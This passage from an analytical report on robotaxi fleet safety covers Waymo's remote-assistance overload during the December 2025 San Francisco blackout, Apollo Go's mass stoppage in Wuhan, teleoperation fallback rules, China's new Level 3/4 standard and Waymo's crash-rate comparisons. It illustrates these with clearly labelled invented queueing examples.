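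Their most far-reaching suggestion is to take the stop into account when defining the ODD. A car would then drive only where an MRM could end at an acceptable level of risk, even if it could handle normal driving elsewhere. This would rule out some motorways without shoulders. It would not have kept Cruise's robotaxi off that street, because stopping there was easy and the car had already stopped.

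## San Francisco, December 2025: a blackout overloads remote assistance

A robotaxi that stops for remote assistance needs someone free to answer. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent more requests than its remote staff could promptly answer, and many cars waited at junctions and in traffic lanes.

### From the substation fire to the restart

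The power cut began with a fire at a substation of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local utility. At its peak it affected about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Of these, 829 drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., according to Waymo's filing (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for robotaxi services. The city's transport agency replied for itself and for the fire, police and emergency departments in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). The table combines these accounts.

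| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 1:09 p.m. | PG&E's outage becomes significant |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | The outage peaks; Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to Waymo's remote staff rise far above the usual number |
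| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later, one of them is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the parking and return of its cars |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stalled cars than at any other time that day |
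| Sunday afternoon | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out |

Waymo explained what happened in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published on 23 December. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was small. That Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. So many signals were dark at once that the requests backed up, and some cars waited for answers at or inside junctions.

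This explains the evening better than the afternoon. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. But a car was already in the firefighters' way at 2:20 p.m., and the city's dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline for emergency services at about 3 p.m. Some of the early stops probably had another cause.

The suspension did not clear the streets quickly. Waymo could stop taking passengers immediately, but cars returning to a depot still had to get past the dark traffic signals.

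### Blocked ambulances and missing numbers

The city counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven incidents, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totaling more than two and a half hours, and one dispatcher spent most of a 53-minute call on hold. Emergency calls from the public were about 40% above average at the time. SFMTA concedes that its records are incomplete and that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the outage.

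Waymo therefore had two overloaded queues, one for requests for remote assistance from cars and one for calls to its hotline from people who needed a car moved. The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo gave no figures for the stalled cars, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it disclosed that its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. SFCTA (2026), a county transportation authority page, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but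 this seems to confuse stops with cars, since the 829 cars averaged about two long stops each.

Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, Waymo's cars would have made more than three quarters of their 7,000 crossings without one. That is a respectable record for each car, but the cars still obstructed traffic. The 96% figure is less informative, because a car that drove on after three minutes counts the same as one that blocked a junction for 40 minutes. At a hearing before the city's supervisors on 2 March, Waymo apologised for the disruption. It would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it had per car or when it would have more capacity.

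### How remote assistance works

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) concerns Aurora's driverless trucks. Waymo's reply, published with Aurora's, describes the process for robotaxis.

A car that meets an ambiguous situation sends a request, which may be a simple question about the scene or a call for a path around an obstacle. Software assigns the request to a free agent certified for that kind of task. The agent reviews the situation and sends back an answer or a suggested path. The car checks the advice against its latest sensor data, then follows, postpones or rejects it. The agent returns to a common pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

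A remote driver, by contrast, steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle, so a video delay of a few tenths of a second can cause a crash. Such a delay matters much less in remote assistance, because the car keeps control of its own movements. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the US and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, lists such delays among its five main findings. In the blackout, however, the harmful delay was the wait for a free agent, which could last minutes.

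Not every company keeps the two roles separate. Tesla's remote staff can drive a robotaxi at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. In California, remote drivers need a special permit, while remote assistants need only a driver's licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

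Companies also differ in what a vehicle does when no answer arrives. Interiano says an Aurora truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars are designed to pull over if they lose a stable connection. The stoppage in Wuhan in March 2026 raises the question of what happens when a whole fleet loses its data link. On 20 December, by Waymo's account, the problem was the number of requests. Waiting for an answer apparently did not trigger a pull-over, so the cars stayed where they were.

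### How many people are on duty

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, roughly half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. It says agents reply in "a matter of seconds" on average and that the car usually resolves the issue before they answer. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff help.

Waymo's figures still allow a rough estimate. Its cars drive about four million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour, which is about 340 miles an hour for each agent on duty. If a request takes an agent 20 seconds (an invented figure), one agent can handle 180 an hour, or about one for every two miles driven. That is probably plenty on an ordinary day, but during a blackout a city car can meet several dark signals within two miles. Only part of Waymo's fleet was in San Francisco, so agents who normally served other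 cities could help answer requests. Even so, the average reply time in ordinary weeks can't show how long a car would wait during a blackout.

### An illustrative queue

All numbers in this example are invented. A fleet of 1,000 cars has 40 assistants, and each request takes 20 seconds. The staff can therefore answer

40 / 20 = 2 requests per second.

Normally a car drives 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds, between requests. The fleet then sends about

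1,000 / 1,200 = 0.83 requests per second.

This keeps about 17 of the 40 assistants busy, and a car hardly ever has to wait for a free one.

In a blackout, a car drives only 2 minutes, or 120 seconds, between requests. If all the cars kept moving, they would send

1,000 / 120 = 8.3 requests per second,

which is more than four times what the staff can answer. The queue doesn't grow forever, though, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It grows until requests arrive only as fast as the staff answer them. At two answers per second, the staff need

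1,000 / 2 = 500 seconds

to answer every car once. Each car thus goes through a cycle of 500 seconds. It drives for 120 of them and spends 20 with an assistant, so the wait is

500 − 120 − 20 = 360 seconds,

or 6 minutes. The car stands still for 380 of the 500 seconds. At any moment, 76% of the fleet, or 760 cars, is therefore standing still.

| Driving time between requests | Wait for an assistant | Cars standing still |
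| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minutes | None | 16 |
| 8 minutes | None | 40 |
| 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 520 |
| 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 760 |

(The table ignores random bunching of requests, which would add a few seconds to the wait in the second row.)

Remote assistance becomes overloaded with little warning. Requests can become two and a half times as frequent with almost no visible effect, but when they double again, half the fleet stops. Something similar may have happened in San Francisco, where traffic signals had been out for hours before the backlog formed.

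The example also shows why a company might think it had enough staff. If cars request help independently of one another, the fleet sends about 50 requests in a normal minute, give or take about 7. The staff can answer 120, and chance would almost never produce that many. But a blackout makes all the cars uncertain at the same time and for the same reason. This is a common-cause failure, even though every car and every assistant is working normally.

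The calculation is too pessimistic in leaving out cars that resolve their requests without help while they wait, and too optimistic in leaving out cars stuck behind other cars. The jam in San Francisco was milder than the one in the example, with about two long stops per car in 11 hours.

### What would shorten the queue

The three basic ways to relieve the staff are to reduce requests, add assistants or put fewer cars on the road. In the example, each measure alone leaves hundreds of cars standing still.

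| Change to the blackout case | Wait for an assistant | Cars standing still |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 minutes | 760 |
| Half as many requests per minute of driving | 4 minutes | 520 |
| Twice as many assistants | 1 minute 50 seconds | 520 |
| Half of the cars withdrawn | 1 minute 50 seconds | 260 |

Any two of these changes together would eliminate the queue, though some combinations would barely do so. A company that made only one change would need a much larger one. With the full fleet and no reduction in requests, for example, it would need 143 assistants, compared with the 17 who are busy on a normal day.

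Waymo has concentrated on reducing requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there are prepared for dark signals and request fewer confirmations. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about failed signals surge. But the alert works only once the surge has begun, which in December was only about an hour before Waymo suspended its service. PG&E's outage had peaked two hours earlier, so information from the utility could have given more warning.

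Fewer confirmations also mean that cars cross more dark junctions without checking with an assistant. Whether this is dangerous depends on how often an assistant's answer would have prevented a mistake, which Waymo has not published. An answer can also cause a mistake, as it did with the school bus in Austin.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require companies to keep backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. These staff would be idle most of the time, so companies have a strong incentive to employ too few. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, brings in more people or makes fewer robotaxis available. That seems sensible, because it ties the number of cars on the road to the number of people who can help them.

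Withdrawing cars works best before a queue of requests forms. Suppose each car in the example needs ten minutes to drive to the depot and sends five requests on the way. The 1,000 cars then send 5,000 requests, which staff need about 42 minutes to answer at two per second. If the cars had left while the signals were still working, they would have reached the depot in little more than ten minutes. Late in a blackout, it is better for cars to park at the nearest suitable place than to cross more dark junctions. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to the depots in waves.

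Waymo now withdraws its cars earlier, at least for storms. On 18 November 2026, it paused its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m. after cars had stalled on flooded streets. It said it had reduced the fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped all service in San Francisco from 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storms. Forecasts make early withdrawal possible, but nobody can forecast a substation fire or an earthquake. Withdrawal also leaves passengers without transport. Bryant Walker Smith accepts it as a short-term measure but points out that a hospital technician still has to get to work.

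### Unblocking cars in the right order

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith comments on images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Smith thinks such a jam may be hard to clear if a company treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system, because some cars have to move before others can.

Suppose car B requests confirmation at a dark junction at 5:00. Car A, stopped just beyond the junction and blocking its exit, sends its own request at 5:03. If every request waits six minutes and the staff answer them in order, B gets permission at 5:06 but cannot move because A still blocks the exit. A moves at 5:09. By then the traffic at the junction has changed, and B may need a new confirmation, which puts it back in the queue and takes another assistant's time. If the staff had answered A first, both cars could have moved after one answer each. The best order therefore depends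 on how many vehicles each answer would free, and on whether one of them is an ambulance.

Smith suspects that robotaxi companies generally have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. This could make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would. Waymo told the supervisors in March that it had created a kind of triage for operational problems. It is not clear whether the triage accounts for cars that block each other.

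Smith also returns to the definition of a minimal risk condition. If a car waits for help in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not, Smith would arguably classify the system as Level 3, whatever the manufacturer calls it. A car that can leave a junction only after an assistant answers relies on someone else for part of its fallback.

### Proof for an earthquake

Philip Koopman, who had criticised Cruise's stopping manoeuvre, thought the incident looked like an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025) rather than a failure of the software in Waymo's cars. His main worry was an earthquake. According to *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, he said regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now require some sort of proof that robotaxis could cope with one. Koopman and Cummings would both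 add conditions to permits once a fleet exceeds a certain size.

Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. San Francisco's agencies similarly asked the CPUC to have companies write emergency plans, test them in joint exercises and update them as their fleets grow. The agencies also want data on the number, duration and location of long stops, which Waymo treats as confidential in its regular reports.

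Waymo replied in its January filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the CPUC's rulemaking. It said its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals and that it had already identified improvements. It also has an incident team on duty around the clock, with more than 100 specialists on call. Waymo opposed fixed response times for its customer support because staffing needs change as the technology improves. That argument has some force, since a required number of staff could soon be out of date, but it is weaker against drills, which test whether the cars get out of the way, however many staff that takes.

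The remedies in the filing would help in another blackout. In an earthquake, cars might also face rubble, closed bridges and broken mobile networks, which a label for dark signals would not resolve. On 4 July 2026, a different cause had the same result. Waymo cars were caught in gridlock in San Francisco after fireworks that drew more than 100,000 people. Some ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*.

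Mayor Daniel Lurie then wrote to California's transportation secretary asking for new state standards, including proof that robotaxi fleets can handle large incidents. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes the letter as citing reports that the manual overrides for emergency crews "did not work as designed". Waymo answered that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons learned. A drill that cut off the remote staff, or multiplied their requests by ten, would show where the cars stopped, though it could not prove that a fleet would cope with a real earthquake.

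California had already changed some of its rules in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*. That should prevent another 53-minute call, if companies comply. The 2026 UN regulations address the problem through a rule on disrupting traffic instead. Local officials in California can also close an area electronically, and Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes. On 20 December the city sent its first message to avoid the fire on Grant Avenue at 5:32 p.m., and 11 minutes later a Waymo car was still blocking the street. A car that needs a confirmation at every dark signal on its way out may be unable to follow even a faster instruction.

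## Wuhan, March 2026: a fleet that stopped at once

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China, and stayed there. Some were on elevated roads with passengers inside. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. According to press reports, the cause was a lost connection to Baidu's servers. During San Francisco's blackout, by contrast, Waymo's cars could still get an answer from a remote assistant if they waited long enough.

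### What police stated and what others reported

Wuhan police began receiving calls about stopped Apollo Go cars at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Traffic police, transport officials and company staff went to the scene. The official statement was short. Firstpost, which carried a Reuters report on the statement, took the figure of 100 cars from a traffic officer in a video. Many of the other details come from the press, including *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published 100 days later.

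| | Police | Press reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of cars | "Numerous"; at least 100, according to the officer in the video | About 80 to 100 |
| Cause | System failure, as a preliminary finding | Lost communication with the cloud platform, which made the cars stop where they were |
| Harm | No injuries | Several rear-end collisions |
| Passengers | All got out safely | One spent almost two hours on an elevated road; some emergency calls failed |

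The two accounts of the harm are compatible, because a rear-end collision doesn't necessarily injure anyone. In both, passengers could open the doors. But Firstpost reports that some hesitated to get out because of heavy traffic, and on an elevated road they may have had nowhere safe to walk.

Passengers' experiences of the emergency button differed. One pressed it repeatedly, but the system cut off each call, and the passenger needed more than 20 phone calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) retells another Chinese outlet's account of a passenger whose car turned a corner and stopped. A message on the screen said to stay inside with the seat belt fastened and that staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the button and got an answer within seconds.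 The agent blamed a network fault, offered a refund and let the passenger leave.

### No published cause

On 2 April the city's transport bureau said it was investigating and would publish its findings. FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Baidu had still not disclosed what triggered the failure or what it had changed. The city does not appear to have published its findings either.

One Baidu customer service representative claimed to know nothing of a widespread malfunction, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, but others told local media about "network abnormalities", EVMagz reports. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suggested that either a cloud communication problem or a flaw in the algorithms had triggered a "safe stop".

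According to passengers, one emergency call from a stopped car got through, and the passenger who rang customer service 20 times eventually reached someone. The public mobile network was therefore probably working in at least some of the affected places, which makes a fault in Baidu's own servers or software more likely than a general network failure. This evidence is weak because voice calls may use a different channel from driving data. The repeated failed calls also suggest that Baidu's staff were overloaded, as Waymo's had been in San Francisco.

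### The suspension and the partial restart

Baidu suspended Apollo Go throughout Wuhan, its largest driverless service area in China at 3,000 square kilometres, on 1 April. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other national agencies then stopped issuing new Level 4 permits, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). They also told local governments to tighten safety reviews. Companies could not expand or start new test projects, and the pause also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had not stopped in Wuhan.

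The pause lasted several months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that authorisations were in force again by 23 July. In early August, Apollo Go cars returned to three districts of Wuhan (Hanyang, Caidian and the economic development zone). FintecDaily describes this as a cautious restart away from the busiest central areas. Users in the development zone completed trips, while some in Caidian placed orders but waited a long time without getting a car.

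Apollo Go also updated its user terms on 18 August to list network faults, interrupted communication, power failures and hacking as known risks that passengers accept by ordering a car. Other drivers, who may run into a robotaxi that stops in front of them, have not agreed to these terms.

### One cause for a hundred stops

Spare computers and separate power supplies can protect a car against common-cause failures inside it, but the cars in a fleet also depend on shared systems outside them.

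| What the cars share | How it can stop many of them | What limits the number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company servers | The cars no longer get data or permissions that they need to drive | Cars that can drive without the servers for a while |
| Mobile network | Masts lose power, or too many people use the network | A second network, unless both depend on the same power supply |
| Maps | Every car receives the same error | Sending each new map to a few cars first |
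| Software | Every car has the same defect | Releasing updates in stages, with a quick way back to the old version |

A problem of the third kind had already occurred in Wuhan in August 2024, when a map fault led Apollo Go to suspend its service there, according to FintecDaily. Waymo's school-bus error was of the fourth kind, since one software release spread it to most of the fleet.

Staged releases limit how many cars a faulty map or software update affects. If 50 of 1,000 cars receive an update first and a defect shows within a day, it affects only those 50. Server failures are harder to contain because every car may depend on the servers all the time. Suppose a server works 99.99% of the time and is down for about 53 minutes a year. One passenger would hardly notice, but if 1,000 cars can't drive without it, they all stop for the same 53 minutes. Dividing the fleet among four independent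 groups of servers would reduce this to 250 cars at a time, but wouldn't protect against a software error shared by all four groups.

The Next Web (2026) calls this correlated failure. It is new for taxis, whose drivers don't normally all stop for the same reason. But it has an analogue in conventional transport, contrary to the article's claim, because a signalling fault can stop many trains at once.

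About 100 stops in one evening are strong evidence of a common cause, even without an official explanation. If 100 independent stops were spread over a month, there would be one about every seven hours, and two would fall within the same minute only about once in nine months.

Suppose the company has 10 recovery crews and each crew needs 30 minutes per car, including the journey. A crew is almost always free when the stops are spread out, but when they all come at once, the crews clear 10 cars every half hour and need five hours to clear them all. The last column uses the invented rate from the earlier fast-road example, a 1 in 1,000 chance per minute that a car stopped in its lane is hit.

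| 100 stops | Average time until cleared | Longest time | Total time in traffic | Expected collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread over a month | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 50 hours | 3 |
| In one minute | 2 hours 45 minutes | 5 hours | 275 hours | 16.5 |

The second row is optimistic, because the crews would have to drive through the traffic jams that the cars had caused. Drivers avoiding one blocked road, including ambulance drivers, might also find the alternative blocked. Yet the monthly number of stops per kilometre would be the same in both cases. Anyone judging a fleet by its records therefore needs to know how many cars stopped at the same time, as well as how often they stopped.

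The analysts quoted by TechNode also say that a "safe stop" may be acceptable for one car, but its designers may not have considered what happens to traffic when a large part of the fleet stops at once.

### What a car can do without its link

A Level 4 car has to perform the fallback without help from a person, so losing its data link should not leave it unable to drive. A company may still want the car to end its trip, because without a link staff can't respond to its requests for help, talk to a passenger who is ill or alert it to a road closure.

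How the car should respond depends on how long the link is down and where the car is. Stopping in a tunnel every time the link drops for a few seconds would create a needless hazard. After a longer interruption, the car might finish the trip but accept no new passengers, or look for a good place to stop. On an elevated road with exits 2 kilometres apart, a car doing 60 km/h is never more than two minutes from the next exit. If it can drive that long without its link, it doesn't need to stop on the elevated road unless something else is wrong with it.

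Remote staff can't replace a car's ability to pull over without a working link, because they need that link too. The Next Web suggests that Waymo's remote staff would make the difference "between inconvenience and entrapment" in an outage like Wuhan's. But Waymo's cars are better protected against such an outage only if they can pull over without a link, as Waymo says they can.

The problem is harder when a car loses its link while it is using remote help. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) examines this case, using "teleoperation" for both remote driving and remote assistance. Companies usually decide where to use teleoperation by measuring network quality, but no measurement can guarantee that the link will hold. A second network helps but doesn't solve the problem, because the manufacturer can't control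 the network masts or how many other people are using them.

A car often requests remote help because it has reached the limit of its ODD, for example at roadworks. If the link fails while the operator is helping, only the ADS is left to control the car, and it wasn't designed for roadworks. Brettin and colleagues point out that relying on it to perform a safe MRM there is close to a paradox.

They therefore propose that a car should use teleoperation only where it can perform an MRM without the link. The area where this is possible becomes the ODD for teleoperation. It can be larger than the ODD of the ADS if the car has a separate system that only has to bring it to a suitable stop. (This departs from ISO 23793-1, which treats the MRM as a function of the ADS.)

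In their example, the ADS can drive on a highway in dry weather. The teleoperation system can also handle rain, including performing an MRM in it, but neither system can handle snow. An authority might therefore permit the car in summer but not in winter. If it snowed in summer, the car would have to begin its MRM as soon as the snow started, while it still could.

### Losing the link in roadworks

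Suppose a remote assistant guides a car at 30 km/h through roadworks that its ADS can't handle. The lane between the cones bends with a radius of 50 metres, and another car follows 10 metres behind. Then the link fails, and the car detects this after half a second. (All these figures are invented.)

First take a car that can't perform an MRM here and can only brake in a straight line. If it goes straight on for d metres while the lane curves away with radius R, it ends up about

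d² / (2 × R)

metres to the side of where it should be. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared (m/s²), it needs 15.7 metres to stop, including the half second before it reacts. That puts it 2.5 metres off course, through the cones and perhaps among the workers. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², it stops after 8.5 metres and is only 0.7 metres off course. But if the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², the second car hits the first at about 25 km/h. Gentle braking endangers the people beside the lane, and hard braking endangers those in the two cars.

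A car with its own system for the MRM keeps following the cones, slows down gradually and stops at the first wide place after the roadworks. This system has to detect cones, people and the edge of the road in the same conditions that were too difficult for the ADS. Its task is still easier than normal driving, because it only has to get the car out of the way at low speed, without working out the rest of the route or merging into fast traffic.

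Under the proposed rule, only the second car may enter the roadworks with remote help. The first has to stop before the roadworks, where its ADS can still perform an MRM, and wait for someone to collect it. The rule would end some trips that remote assistants could have completed without trouble. It would also make remote assistance less appealing commercially, since companies often present it as a way for a car to get past whatever its ADS can't handle.

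Brettin and colleagues accept this drawback, except perhaps in emergencies such as natural disasters. They also concede that a system that can perform the MRM on its own is in effect a Level 4 system. A company that hires remote staff to avoid building a Level 4 system would therefore still have to build one for the MRM. The paper contains no tests of a real vehicle, but its central argument doesn't depend on them. A car that needs the link to stop safely can't be safe if the link can fail anywhere.

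It is less clear that the rule would have prevented the Wuhan stoppage. The cars did stop, apparently on ordinary city roads that they drove every day. The answer depends on whether a stop in the lane of an elevated road counts as an adequate MRM. Brettin and colleagues would not call a manoeuvre an MRM if the car carries it out without analysing its surroundings. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its link on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another car behind it. They judged this unsafe even when the car braked no harder than a human driver would.

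### China's mandatory standard

On 30 July 2026 China issued its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles but not to automated parking. The standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024, according to *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026).

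The ministry published a draft of the standard for comment in February, before the Wuhan stoppage, according to FintecDaily. IGARR's *China* (2026) described its requirements for both levels on 26 March, five days before the stoppage. The stoppage could still have influenced the final wording, because the comment period ended on 13 April and the drafters finished a revised version on 16 June, but no published account shows that it did.

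Three of the requirements matter most here.

According to 凤凰网's July paraphrase of the June version, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, an ADS must carry out a reasonable control strategy with its own onboard system and may not leave the problem to remote staff. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance, but the wording of this clause may have changed.

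**Remote help at Level 4.** The draft from before the stoppage already restricted remote assistance. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, which relies on an AI-generated translation, says the draft allowed it when the system could not handle a situation, such as a collision or a malfunction, or when a passenger made a request. The draft also required manufacturers to monitor the communication link. Together with the June clause, this comes close to the rule Brettin and colleagues propose, under which a car may get remote help where its ADS can't cope but must still be able to control itself there if the help stops.

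If the driver of a Level 3 car doesn't or physically can't take over in time, the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). EVMagz reports that under the Chinese consultation draft, this could include changing lanes and stopping where the car does not obstruct traffic, with hazard lights and alerts active until the car is safe. Sidley adds that the system must be capable of such a lane change. UN Regulation No. 157 requires this only of systems that drive faster than 60 km/h, so the Chinese draft seems stricter for systems limited to lower speeds.

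The third requirement applies when a driver fails to take over, so it doesn't clearly apply to a robotaxi with no driver. Whether such a car would pass depends largely on what counts as a "reasonable" strategy after a lost link. Sidley criticises the draft for leaving such words undefined and for treating Level 4 more briefly than Level 3. If an approval authority accepted a stop in the lane as reasonable, cars that behaved like those in Wuhan might pass.

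Authorities will assess the manufacturer's safety management and safety documents, and testing organisations will then test the vehicle on tracks, on roads and in simulation, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). A track test could easily include cutting a car's link to see where it stops. But a test of one car can't show whether the company's servers could stop 100 cars at once, or how long passengers would wait.

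Some local rules cover the operator as well as the car. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to the rules, summarises the measures Shanghai adopted in October 2026 for test and demonstration vehicles. They require one remote safety officer per car by default, or one for every three cars with special approval. When a driverless car can't move, the company must send staff to it within 15 minutes. The 10 crews in the earlier example could meet that deadline for nearly all of 100 stops spread over a month, but for only 10 if all 100 cars stopped in the same minute.

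## Waymo's crash record: what miles driven can show

Companies that run driverless cars in the US must report crashes to NHTSA, but they don't have to report how far they drive. Without the mileage, nobody can tell whether 50 crashes are many or few. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of the institute's own study, notes that only Waymo provides its driverless mileage. Its record is therefore the closest thing available to an experiment comparing driverless fleets with human drivers in real traffic, although nobody assigned the miles at random.

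### The record up to June 2026

Waymo's latest data release covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities. For three kinds of crash, it compares Waymo's count with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio, with 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.15) |
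| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 (0.15 to 0.21) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.18 (0.15 to 0.23) |

A ratio of 0.18 means 82% fewer crashes. The intervals are rough calculations from the crash counts that Waymo's percentages imply (about 3, 183 and 80), and they treat the human rates as exact. Chance can't explain differences this large, even for serious injuries, where the count is only about 3.

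The method has been peer-reviewed, but the newest figures have not. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. That pattern has continued in the latest release, with 15 intersection crashes involving injuries, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had.

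The five cities contribute very unequally.

| City | Miles, in millions | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles: humans | Serious-injury crashes: Waymo | Serious-injury crashes: expected from humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1 | 10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 2 | 33 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0 | 10 |
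| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 4 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0 | 2 |

The last two columns are approximate counts calculated from the published rates. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, but this is weak evidence, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had no such crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. The reduction in Atlanta's injury crashes is much better evidence because it is based on more crashes.

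### Choosing the human drivers

A comparison between robotaxis and human drivers depends on whether the human rate counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Official statistics usually count crashes, whereas a robotaxi company counts its own cars that crashed. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. For the US in 2022, Waymo gives 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the first figure would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as crash-prone, relative to human drivers, as it was. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers.

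The benchmark also covers only passenger vehicles, in the same counties, on roads other than freeways. Even so, some streets are more dangerous than others. In an invented city, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and they do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does four fifths of its driving downtown and has 3 injury crashes per million miles seems slightly worse than the average driver. But people who drove where the fleet drives would have had

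0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2,

so the fleet is actually 42% better. Waymo makes this kind of adjustment area by area. It can't do the same for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the omission probably counts against Waymo if its cars do more night driving than other traffic.

Waymo also adjusts for crashes that people don't report. It uses an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so it divides the human injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit its cities. It doesn't correct the other two outcomes for underreporting, and they show reductions at least as large, so the result doesn't depend on this estimate.

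### An outside check

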